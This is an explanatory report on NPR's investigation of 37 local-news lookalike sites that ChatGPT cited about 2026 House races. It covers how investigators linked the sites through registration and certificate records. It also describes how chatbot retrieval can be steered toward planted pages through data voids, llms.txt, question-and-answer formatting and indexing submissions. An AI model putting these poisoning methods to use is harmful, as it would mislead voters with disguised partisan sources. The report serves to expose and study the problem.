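# NPR's investigation of 37 websites that ChatGPT cited as local news before the 2026 US midterms

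## What did NPR report, and who did which part of the work?

On October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, NPR reported that ChatGPT was citing websites that looked like local news outlets and promoted Democratic candidates. NPR had asked the chatbot about competitive races for the House of Representatives. About half of the answers linked to at least one such site, and NPR could not find out who ran the sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary of NPR's article published the next day.

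The sites belong to a network of 37 that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified. Ten of them look like local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, is presented as a news source for Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but when NPR reviewed it, all 16 of its stories were about Sean McCann, a state legislator running in Michigan's 4th Congressional District. Each of the ten candidates is also the sole subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. The network also covers candidates for state and local office. One site, the Wolverine State Report, covered five city council candidates in Michigan. Most of the candidates across the network are Democrats, though some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

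### How a chatbot comes to cite a website

A language model is trained on text collected before a certain date, so without web search it has little information about a candidate who entered a race this year. When a question calls for current information, the chatbot's software typically writes one or more search queries, sends them to a search index and gets back a list of pages. It passes text from some of those pages to the model along with the question. The model uses that material to write an answer, with links to the pages it drew on. These links, called citations, show where statements supposedly came from, but they don't guarantee that anyone at the AI company has ever looked at the sites.

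When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th District care about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan." It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon for this comparison, but the site writes about only one of the candidates.

A conventional search engine would have left voters to judge more of the sources themselves. CNN Newsource's *News in the Age of AI Search* (2026), a paper for local newsrooms, describes the shift from lists of links to direct answers. People looking at a page of links see the names of several outlets and can skip one they have never heard of. A chatbot chooses the sources for them, and an unfamiliar outlet's name may appear only as a small link after a sentence.

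Chatbots refer to local news articles more often than to national ones, and rarely to paywalled articles, even those that rank high on Google, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Both tendencies would favor a free site named after a town. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, have shown that people who want to influence a chatbot can target "data voids," topics with little authoritative information. A city council race is probably a data void, and so is one House challenger's position on the cost of living. A few new articles could make up much of the search results on such a topic.

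Partisan material was reaching voters through ChatGPT before the 37 sites existed. In November 2024, when ChatGPT's search feature was new, the journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked it "Who should I vote for?" and got recommendations on Florida's ballot amendments from *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. But *Reason* is open about its politics, so a reader who noticed the source could take its views into account.

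It is harder to say how many voters rely on such answers. According to ISD, roughly 10 percent of Americans get news from chatbots, and 60 percent read AI-generated summaries of search results. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) opens with a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. WTOP reported that voters used to talk to campaign canvassers about whatever had gone viral that week, but now bring up what ChatGPT said.

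### Local-news lookalikes before 2026

A local-news lookalike is a site that presents itself as a local news outlet but exists to promote a candidate, a party or a cause. People who study such sites often call them "pink slime," after a meat byproduct that processors add to ground beef. Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost* (2022) says that the articles need not be false, and that both left and right increasingly use the tactic to launder advocacy. Readers mistake campaign material for the work of a reporter with no stake in the race.

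Allies of both parties have run lookalike local news sites, but the vast majority belong to one network, Metric Media, which favors Republicans. *Pink Slime*, from the Tow Center at Columbia Journalism School, puts the network at more than 1,100 sites. The center began tracking it in 2019, and its first count, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of pink slime local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories*, was at least 450. Two businessmen, Brian Timpone and Bradley Cameron, launched more than a thousand sites under the Metric Media name before the 2020 election.

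Most of the sites' content was press releases and stories that software generated from public data, with some political advocacy scattered among them. The automation was sometimes obvious, as in a series of articles meant to show that Democrats had gained in places where election offices received grants from a nonprofit that Mark Zuckerberg funded. The headline for Jasper County, South Carolina, where Democrats had not gained, said that their support "rises -3%."

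Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024), which found that headline, also reported that four nonprofits and four political action committees (PACs, groups that raise and spend money on elections) paid the network more than $14 million in 2021 and 2022. Over half came from two PACs and a nonprofit that the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein backed. Besides articles, the money paid for services including text messages, robocalls and printed newspapers. Arizonans received the *Grand Canyon Times* in the mail in 2022, with pages paid for by a PAC supporting the Republican Senate candidate Blake Masters. Some of the payments came to light late because the tax returns of American nonprofits become public only after a year or two. In February 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that Metric Media had filed more than nine thousand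 public records requests in the previous year.

Democratic operatives built networks of their own. In October 2022, Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* described at least 51 locally branded sites, including the Mile High Sentinel and the Southern Colorado Times. Candidates then referred to the sites in their ads, which made the party's own attack lines look like press coverage. *Just in time for the midterms*, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, covered more sites from the same year, including The Michigan Independent and The Ohio Independent. NewsGuard found an apparent link between these sites and The American Independent, a progressive organization founded by the Democratic operative David Brock.

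Other sites like these 37 were active in the 2026 campaign. Piedmont Exedra's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* reported that a California outlet called the Courier ran stories with a conservative slant and did not disclose its owners or funding.

Sites like these have struggled to find readers. Cordeiro, in *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, analyzed Metric Media's output from 2019 to 2024 and found limited engagement. Masters lost in 2022, as did the candidates for governor of Illinois and Texas supported by PACs that paid the network, although these defeats are weak evidence of the sites' effect. A chatbot could help such sites reach readers, because someone who asks ChatGPT about affordability in western Michigan could get the Kalamazoo Beacon's version of the race without ever having heard of the site.

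### Who found what

VisionHeight discovered the network, identified its 37 sites, gathered technical data on when they went up, and wrote a report. Its *Resource center* lists the report under October 2026 as "Someone Is Manipulating Your AI to Swing Your Vote". According to the one-sentence description there, the network went up in a single evening and feeds chatbots ready-made answers about the midterms. Searches did not find the report's own page, so other details about the report come from NPR's article, as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

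Elections are an unusual subject for VisionHeight. It sells software that gives companies early warning of hackers by looking for the servers and web addresses they prepare in the weeks before an attack. Its other case studies concern a Chinese espionage campaign against telecom companies and an attack on Polish energy infrastructure. According to VisionHeight's *About Us*, founders Guy Amir and Nitsan Daniel both spent eight years building cyber intelligence products for governments, and Amir also served six years in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Startupim's business directory entry, *Vision Height Ltd*, lists the firm as a private Israeli company founded in 2025, with ten employees in September 2026.

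VisionHeight has a commercial interest in the story, because its product is designed to catch activity much like this, where a cluster of websites appears overnight, weeks before it has any effect. The report's title also claims that the sites were manipulative and meant to swing votes, which registration data can't prove. These are reasons to be careful with the firm's framing, but they give less reason to doubt its dates, because a second investigator collected data on those.

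Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus, had no part in VisionHeight's research. Both he and VisionHeight gathered domain registration records and digital certificate records. A domain registration record is the registry's entry for a web address, including the time of registration. A digital certificate is a file that lets a site offer encrypted connections, and public logs normally record when a certificate authority issued it. Outsiders can therefore check these dates without relying on VisionHeight. The records help show whether the sites have a common operator, meaning whoever registered, built and ran them. They are less useful for estimating the size of the network, because looking up the 37 known addresses will not reveal other sites.

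NPR itself produced the finding about ChatGPT's citations. Its reporters reviewed the sites, including the source code, where the Beacon labels its stories as "news articles." They wrote 37 questions and ran them on ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search. They also looked for the sites' operator, sought comment from candidates, Democratic groups and the two technology companies, and interviewed academics, including Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who studies online influence campaigns.

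The whole affair fits into seven weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| September 15 | Someone sets up all 37 sites, registering all but one within eight minutes | VisionHeight and Sjöstedt |
| September and October | Articles appear on the sites in batches | VisionHeight |
| Early October | At least one site reaches the first page of Google's results | VisionHeight |
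| October 22 and 23 | NPR runs its questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search | NPR |
| October 30 | NPR publishes its article | NPR |
| November 3 | Election day | |

So the sites were little more than five weeks old when ChatGPT cited them to NPR. Earlier networks took longer to assemble. The Democratic sites that Axios described in October 2022 had been appearing since 2021, and the Tow Center had already counted hundreds of Metric Media sites in 2019, ahead of the 2020 election.

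## What evidence tied the 37 sites to one operator?

The main evidence is timing. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt found that all 37 sites were set up on September 15 and that all but one were registered within the same eight minutes. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR said that multiple indicators suggested a shared operator. The registration times are the most specific of these.

### How investigators link websites

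Investigators usually begin with the domain registration. When a customer buys a name from a registrar, such as GoDaddy or Namecheap, the registry that runs the ending (.com, for example) adds the name to its database and records the time, which the customer can't backdate. The public part of the record also lists the registrar and the domain's name servers, the machines that computers query to find out where a site is hosted. Two domains with the same creation time, registrar and unusual name servers probably came from one customer. Default name servers are much weaker evidence, because registrars assign them to unrelated customers. Slides from RIPE 90, a meeting of network operators, describe a method for finding batches of domains that excludes these defaults.

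If a few sites are the only ones at an IP address, they probably have the same owner. But many sites now use companies such as Cloudflare, which shows visitors its own address instead of the address of the customer's server. Sharing that kind of address is almost worthless as evidence of a common owner. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) found more than 230,000 malicious domains on each of the two busiest addresses in its data.

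Certificate logs add another date. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls a domain before issuing a certificate, so the log entry shows roughly when someone began preparing the site for visitors. One certificate can also cover several domains, and if two sites share a certificate, that is good evidence that the same person or company administered both.

The pages can also contain clues, such as the similar layouts, file names and stock text of sites built from one template. The news site The Markup reported in January 2026 that some conservative lookalikes even mentioned in their privacy policies that they were projects of Lincoln Media. Tracking codes are usually better evidence than templates, which anyone can buy. A publisher who uses Google's analytics or advertising services puts an account identifier in the code of each page. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) treats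 sites with the same identifier as closely related or under one owner, since some of the identifiers determine who receives the advertising money. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) describes a cluster of 73 news sites found through shared identifiers and then traced to an Australian publisher through their footers and privacy policies.

The reported evidence linking the 37 sites consists of registration times, certificates and page features. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no match in registrar, name servers, hosting or tracking codes. The investigators may well have looked for one, since VisionHeight advertises that it links IP addresses, domains, certificates and networks. *Hybrid Threat Intelligence*, a service page from Erebus, a Stockholm firm that is probably Sjöstedt's, also lists registration chains, hosting, historical domain records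 and certificate logs. Perhaps they found nothing distinctive, which would be unsurprising for sites on a popular host. A shared advertising account or unusual name server would have strengthened the evidence from timing.

### Thirty-six registrations in eight minutes

The 36 registrations in eight minutes averaged about one every 13 seconds. Someone who searched for and bought each name separately could hardly have kept up that pace. More likely, the customer gave the registrar a list of names and paid for them together, or ran a script that ordered them through the registrar's API, which accepts requests from other programs. Both are ordinary services. Of the 31 registrars examined in *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), 18 let customers search for many names at once and 12 let software register domains automatically.

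For a bulk order, though, 13 seconds per name is slow. In *Bulk Registrations Uncovered*, Deacon examined one day's registrations from September 2024 and found 109 blocks of at least 20 domains registered in one minute. The largest had 163, or nearly three a second. The 36 names may therefore have been registered in several smaller orders, or a script may have paused between registrations, perhaps to set up each site. Exact registration times would help distinguish these possibilities, but Bot Mutiny gives only the eight-minute window.

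It is very unlikely that unrelated people registered 36 political sites of such similar design in the same eight minutes by coincidence. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues collected data on about 17 million domains registered under generic endings such as .com in the first three months of 2025. That is roughly 1,050 in an average eight minutes, and very few of those would concern elections. In January 2026 the security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote," according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*. Together that is about one every ten minutes. The rate may have been higher by September, and a name like Kalamazoo Beacon contains neither word, but 36 such sites would still be far more than usual for eight minutes.

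VisionHeight may have used registration times to find the sites. If it started with one site and searched for other domains registered in the same few minutes, the sites it found would have similar registration times because of how it searched. But the search method would not explain why so many of the roughly thousand domains registered in those minutes were similar sites promoting candidates.

Researchers have used this kind of reasoning against spammers for years. In *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013) divided 12.8 million new .com domains into five-minute periods and modeled how many each registrar would normally register. Many registrars had spikes that were very unlikely under the model, and spammers' domains were much more common in the spikes than outside them. The researchers usually couldn't see who had placed the orders,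 so they inferred customers' behavior from the pattern at each registrar.

Cheadle and colleagues at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, checked the inference against a registrar's account records. They sorted domains by registrar and name servers, then linked registrations within each group into batches if they were no more than five seconds apart. Batches of at least eight domains nearly always belonged to one account holder, and they found no mistakes in batches of ten or more. Smaller batches were less reliable because unrelated customers sometimes ordered at the same moment.

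Thirty-six domains is well above that threshold, but they might not have qualified as a batch. If they were registered at even intervals of 13 seconds, none would be close enough to another to be grouped. They would also need to share a registrar and name servers, and Bot Mutiny doesn't report whether they did. Cheadle and colleagues warn about windows of five to ten minutes because an unrelated domain from the same registrar can easily fall into one.

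Other definitions of a batch are looser. Mashood and Nabeel require only five domains with the same registrar and creation date, and 78 percent of the attackers' domains in their data met that standard. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) requires the same registration time, the same registrar and similar names. Similar names are a suitable test for phishing sites, which often have near-identical addresses, but would be a poor one for sites meant to look like separate local newspapers, such as "Kalamazoo Beacon" and "Wolverine State Report", which have no words in common. For this network, similar content has to replace similar names as evidence of a common operator, and it is probably stronger evidence.

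### One customer, perhaps several clients

The timing is strong evidence that one customer registered at least 36 of the sites, but weaker evidence about who wanted them. A web agency could register domains for ten campaigns in one sitting, and a consultant could register as many for a single political committee. The registration records might look identical in both cases.

Resellers sell domains through a larger registrar, often along with hosting or other web services. Cheadle and colleagues suspect that delays in resellers' systems can give different customers' orders almost the same timestamp, which might explain why some batches of more than 1,000 domains seemed to have nothing else in common. But an ordinary reseller's backlog would include shops, restaurants and personal pages. A backlog could have produced this cluster only if the reseller specialized in political sites, and then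 the sites would probably still have had one builder.

Registering domains in bulk is not suspicious by itself. Deacon found companies apparently protecting a brand and investors buying names to resell, but also a block of 115 random-looking domains that all appeared on a spam blocklist within a day. So the eight-minute window helps show that the sites belong together, but judging whether they were deceptive requires looking at what they published.

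### The registration outside the window

One site was registered outside the eight minutes, although its setup date was also September 15. Bot Mutiny doesn't say whether it was registered before or after the others. It could have been an early trial run, an afterthought, or a replacement for a name that someone else already owned.

The exception hardly affects the case for the other 36 sites. The timing evidence for the exception itself is much weaker, because people register about 190,000 generic domains on an average day, based on figures from Cheadle and colleagues. Whether it belongs to the network depends mainly on its content and construction. Its inclusion suggests that VisionHeight had evidence beyond the eight-minute window, since a search confined to those minutes would have missed it.

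Sjöstedt and VisionHeight agree on the dates, but both used the same kinds of records, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the sites have one operator.

### What the sites have in common

The paired news and opinion sites for the ten House candidates, which make up 20 of the 37, are better independent evidence. Separate groups of supporters would be unlikely to settle on the same pairing ten times, and to do it on the same day, even if each had thought of building a fake newspaper.

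Every site also had an llms.txt file, a plain-text list of its articles for language models to read. Most websites don't have one, so it is stronger evidence of a connection than a popular page layout would be. But the file might come from a tool or template that several people used, so it is better evidence of a shared builder than of a shared owner.

The certificate dates also indicate that the sites were set up on the day their domains were registered, and articles began appearing the same month. Whoever bought the domains therefore seems to have planned to use them all from the start, rather than leave them unused. If the domains had been resold to unconnected buyers, the sites would probably have varied more in when they went up and how they worked.

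### Did AI write the articles?

VisionHeight reported that the volume of articles, which appeared in batches, suggested the operator may have used AI to write them. That is plausible, but volume is poor evidence of AI use. Posting in batches is even weaker evidence, because ordinary publishing software lets an editor prepare articles over several days and release them together.

If each of the 37 sites had published 16 stories, as the Kalamazoo Beacon had, the total would be 592, or about 13 a day between September 15 and October 30. The real total may be quite different, because Bot Mutiny gives a story count only for the Beacon. A few paid writers could produce 13 stories a day, especially if they worked from the candidates' press releases and policy pages. Large volumes of automated news also predate chatbots, as Metric Media's sites show.

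Investigators sometimes find direct evidence of AI writing and don't have to infer it from the number of articles. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* describes a network that the security firm DoubleVerify named AutoBait. Its operators had left their instructions to a language model in the sites' code, including requests for "ultra-literal" headlines and emotion in every paragraph. NPR examined the source code of the sites promoting Democrats, but Bot Mutiny reports no leftover prompts there.

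The operators in the AutoBait case spent less than $2.25 on each article page. At that price, 592 pages would cost about $1,300. This low cost makes AI an obvious choice for anyone with 37 sites to fill, which makes VisionHeight's suggestion more believable. It also means the number of articles doesn't rule out a single operator, because one person with a language model could produce them all without a newsroom.

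### Why the records don't name the owner

Public domain records can often link websites without showing who owns them. Anyone can look up a domain's creation date, registrar and name servers. The customer's name, address and email used to be public too, so investigators could search for other domains registered with the same details. Many registrars now redact those details, largely because of European privacy law, or replace them with those of a privacy service. Interisle's *Criminal Abuse of Domain Names* argued that this left investigators with less information about criminals who could register thousands of domains in minutes.

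Domain owners can hide their names with little effort or money. Nosyk and colleagues found that free privacy protection was available for 96.6 percent of the phishing domains they studied. Where it wasn't free, it cost between $0.18 and $19.07 a year. Many people use it for innocent reasons, such as keeping their home address off the internet, so it is very weak evidence of a site's purpose.

In one of Deacon's examples, someone registered 34 domains through the registrar Porkbun in one minute, all with names ending in "sparkaccelerator.com." The domains almost certainly belonged together, but the registrant entry gave only the name of a privacy service and its address in North Carolina. Deacon could not tell whether the buyer was a company launching a brand or an investor hoping to resell the names.

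A registrar normally has information that the public record lacks, including account and payment records. Cheadle and colleagues therefore needed a registrar's help to test their method, and even then they received only anonymized totals. Similar records could confirm whether one account registered the 37 sites, though the name on it could be false or belong to a contractor.

Without such records, outsiders need a link to something with a known owner. Citizen Lab traced 123 fake local news sites to a Chinese public relations firm because the sites shared infrastructure with the firm's official website. Similarities among the 37 sites can't provide that link. A published company name may not identify the owner either. The Main Street Sentinel, a left-wing site from 2022, listed a company as its publisher, but the company's only listed officer was a registered agent service, according to Columbia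 Journalism Review's *One super PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site*.

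## How were the sites built to be picked up by chatbots?

NPR described four features that could help chatbots find or use the sites. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for AI companies. Every site has an llms.txt file, and many of the articles are written as questions and answers. The Kalamazoo Beacon's source code also labels its stories as news articles, though Bot Mutiny doesn't mention that label for any other site.

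The features are fairly good evidence that the operator wanted chatbots to use the sites, but that doesn't mean the features worked. ChatGPT can cite a page only if its software can fetch the page, a search returns it, and the model selects it over the other results. A feature could help with one of these steps but not the others.

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) credit the term to Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding citations to a page ranked fifth among the sources could raise its presence in AI answers by up to 115 percent. But Aggarwal's team gave the model a fixed set of pages, so their experiments couldn't show whether a search would have found the rewritten page.

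### Permission for AI crawlers

Websites normally state their rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at the site's root. Bot Mutiny doesn't say where the network's permissions appear, but robots.txt is the most likely place. Crawlers that follow the convention can already access a site that has no such file, so allowing a crawler by name has an effect only if another rule in the file would have blocked it.

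OpenAI runs several of these programs. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for search, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages to answer users' questions. Allowing GPTBot could hardly have mattered by late October, because the sites were only five weeks old.

Permission in robots.txt seems to make no difference to ChatGPT-User. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages containing secret codes on their own servers, asked AI services questions that required the codes, and checked the server logs. They never saw ChatGPT-User request robots.txt, while Anthropic's equivalent had nearly always read the file within the hour before it fetched a page. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a person triggers the request. Permission could still affect crawlers that collect pages before anyone asks a question, although *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt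 directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found that compliance varied among bots.

The permissions are more useful as evidence of intent. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, a survey of about 4 million domains by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, found that site owners who write rules for AI mostly want to restrict it. Someone who lists AI crawlers to allow them has probably thought about chatbots. That isn't a sign of wrongdoing, since *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, in Campaigns & Elections, advises candidates to build pages that machines can read and to stop using robots.txt to block bots.

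Being open to crawlers may also help a site when better sources are closed to them. If a real newspaper in Kalamazoo kept crawlers out, for example, the Beacon would have less competition. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, found in February that AI tools could see far-right sites and sites with "very low" factual integrity more easily than center-left or highly factual ones, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

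### The llms.txt files

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in 2024 so that language models could find a site's main pages without working through its HTML. Unlike robots.txt, it does not set rules for which pages crawlers may visit. AI companies do not have to read it.

Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no such file. The available counts agree with her:

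| Who counted | Sample | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) | Random sample of sites it could fetch | 11.7% |
| SE Ranking's *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* | Nearly 300,000 domains | 10.1% |
| Linehan, in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* | 137,210 domains using analytics from the search-marketing company Ahrefs | 28% |

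Ahrefs' customers pay more attention to search than most site owners, so Linehan treats 28 percent as an upper bound.

Having an llms.txt file is weaker evidence of intent than the file's rarity suggests, because many site owners never decided to have one. Common Crawl, which archives much of the public web, found that about 68 percent of the files came from templates. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41 percent. If the operator used a builder or plugin that adds llms.txt automatically, all 37 sites could have the file without the operator choosing to add it. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the software behind the sites.

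Little evidence suggests that the llms.txt files helped. Linehan found that 97 percent of them received no requests in May 2026. Bots that retrieve pages for AI search made only 1.1 percent of the requests to the rest. SE Ranking found no relationship between having the file and how often chatbots cited a domain. Search Atlas, another search-marketing company, compared 13,911 domains with 83,387 records of visibility on six AI platforms. It found that most of the apparent advantage of sites with better llms.txt files came from how authoritative their domains were.

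All three companies sell search-marketing tools, and they compared existing sites instead of adding llms.txt to some and not others. But their results agree with Google's advice. In May, Google told site owners that they didn't need files like llms.txt to appear in its AI search features, but days later its Chrome team released a tool that checks for one. John Mueller of Google explained that the file was a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read software documentation, and that other sites didn't need to worry about it.

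Every site in the network had the file, so NPR's results can't separate its effect from that of other factors. Gemini cited none of the sites, so the file was evidently not enough to get them cited there.

### Articles written as questions and answers

An article headed with a voter's question could closely match what someone types into ChatGPT. Marketing guides often recommend this format, usually as a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ). In the best test of this advice, *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days and collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations.

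Pages with an FAQ block had more citations than pages without one. But successful websites are also more likely to use FAQ blocks. The blocks appeared on 43 percent of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and only 23 percent from the least-cited quarter. When Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website, the advantage disappeared, as it did for other recommended features:

| Page feature | Difference in citations, all websites compared | Difference within the same website |
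|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant.

Among pages on the same website, those with a paragraph that closely matched one of the questions received more citations. A match one standard deviation closer went with 9.5 percent more citations from ChatGPT. A matching title helped on Gemini but not on ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into its own search queries. A question-and-answer article might therefore do well because it directly answers a likely question, but an ordinary paragraph with the same answer might do just as well.

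Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. For *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) analyzed about two million citations for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks businesses' visibility in AI answers. Among page features, overlap with the company's own test prompts best predicted citations. Their evidence on FAQ sections is inconsistent. According to the paper's summary, the benefit vanishes or reverses when pages on the same website are compared, but the results include a small positive effect of about 5 percent more citations. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), which examines how much a cited page shapes the answer, reports slightly less influence for question-and-answer pages than for others, though without controls for length or quality.

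In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect and recorded which version the model cited first, over 252,000 trials. Being on topic, being listed first and having a recent date all had large effects. Neither dividing the text into sections nor replacing a promotional tone with a neutral one had a consistent effect. The result for tone suggests that one-sidedness alone might not make a model less likely to cite a page. More detailed reviews generally did better, and a site devoted to one candidate can go into a lot of detail about that candidate.

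These experiments and data sets concern shopping and business software, not elections, and AI companies may handle political questions differently. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, also points out that formatting might help a search find a page without making the model more likely to cite it.

### The news label

The label in the Beacon's code is probably schema.org markup, a standard set of tags that describe a page to software and that readers don't see. Publishing software can add these tags automatically, so the label is only modest evidence of intent, although somebody may have had to choose "news article" over a plainer description.

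A site that wants chatbots to cite it on politics has an obvious reason to look like a news outlet to them. Evertune, which tracks brands in AI answers, ran 63,000 election prompts in July and found that the answers relied on news sites more than answers to its other prompts did. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* also found that chatbots mostly cite news coverage when they answer political questions. But chatbots could be citing established outlets because of their reputation, which a site can't gain by labeling itself as news.

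Research is divided on whether markup helps a page get cited. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between citation and structured data, the general name for such markup. The study covered Brave, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, so it provides no direct evidence about ChatGPT. It also compared different websites. Markup looked useful to Chen and Koudas when they did the same, but not when they compared pages on the same site. However, they tested schema.org markup of any kind, and a news label might have a different effect.

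Chen and Koudas also tested whether publishers' names affect how models rank products, by showing models the same facts with the names visible or hidden. For ChatGPT's model, revealing the names changed the rankings only 1.3 times as much as running an identical prompt again. If that holds for elections, then once a Kalamazoo Beacon page was among the results, the site's newspaper-like name would have helped it little and its obscurity would have hurt it little. The name may have mattered more to the people who read the answer.

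### Data voids

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had few other pages to cite. Chen and Koudas reran their questions in a way that let them see ChatGPT's searches, and all 22,315 pages it cited had appeared in the search results. How often and how high a page appeared in those results explained 32 percent of the variation in citations among pages on the same website, while the page's own features explained 2.8 percent. A page also didn't need to rank well on Google, since 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

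Competition in those searches is weakest in data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Guerra and colleagues tested how easily someone could exploit these voids. They identified or created 56 of them, published a page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in the response in 31 percent of conditions. The figure was 42 percent for pages on established domains and on new domains that the researchers had manually submitted for indexing. Only about a quarter of the responses that used or cited the planted material included a warning.

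The network's domains were new too. The lower overall rate implies that new domains do badly when their owners wait for search engines to discover them, so the operator may have submitted the sites for indexing. That ordinary step would perhaps have helped more than adding llms.txt.

The comparison isn't exact, because Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already prompted users to search for a particular term, such as the name of a made-up supplement, while NPR asked about real candidates in ordinary language. Sean McCann, a sitting state legislator, already had a web presence, so any void was probably limited to pages comparing his position on affordability with his opponents'.

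Chen and Koudas's second data set is a closer parallel. It covers 55 questions about business software from small vendors that ChatGPT's model had little information about. A website's authority was associated with more citations in the home internet market, but not in this one. The odds that ChatGPT mentioned a vendor in its answer were about 40 times higher when it cited an outside page that named the vendor, compared with four times higher for internet providers. ChatGPT's answers about a little-known candidate may depend on search results in the same way. If so, a page on a five-week-old site could have a large effect.

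A Russian influence operation has exploited this weakness before with fake local news sites, including the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post." *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the operation's claims about 32 percent of the time in NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024. Another Russian project, the Pravda network, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week on about 150 sites, and Sadeghi attributes its success partly to the repetition of its claims. But Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others that explains citations of Kremlin-linked sites by data voids rather than volume.

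The Beacon had only 16 stories, so volume can't explain much of why ChatGPT cited it. The most likely explanation is that its articles directly answered questions that few other sources covered, and such an article needs little else to be a good search result. Judging by the published research, llms.txt and the markup were probably unnecessary.

### What campaigns were doing openly

Candidates from both parties were trying to influence chatbots in 2026, mostly through their own websites. A spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee told NOTUS that any campaign ignoring chatbots risked falling behind. In June, the Run for Something Action Fund, which recruits young progressive candidates, released CampSight, a tool that assesses what chatbots can find about a candidate.

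Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, used one of its reports. According to The Straits Times, he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign site. A chatbot that had recommended his primary opponent, citing her focus on small businesses, favored Lloyd afterwards. This is weak evidence for the format, because the page also gave the chatbot information it had lacked, and answers vary anyway. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's citations overlapped by only 15 percent when they asked the same question twice in one day.

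Some consultants offered to do more than improve a candidate's website. Reuters obtained a pitch that the Texas firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts (*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, Reddit and YouTube content, and paid placements on websites that the models already cite. It would then monitor the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no indication that it accepted the plan.

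The network's methods were therefore not unusual. Lloyd's page had the same format as many of the network's articles, and Visigent planned to publish on a much larger scale. But when ChatGPT cites Lloyd's campaign site, the link shows that the information comes from the candidate, while a link to the Kalamazoo Beacon appears to come from a local newspaper. The paired opinion site can then look like a second independent source. Visigent's paid placements could also obscure where the information came from if the host sites didn't label them, so labeling affects whether such tactics are deceptive.

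## How often did chatbots cite the sites, and how far can the test be trusted?

ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of 37 answers. NPR's reporters had put the same 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23, asking each service each question once. The match between 37 questions and 37 sites is a coincidence. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Service | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 answers cited a local-news lookalike and two cited a state-level site from the network |
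| Gemini | No answer cited the network, and Gemini declined seven questions |
| Google search | None of the sites appeared on the first page of results |
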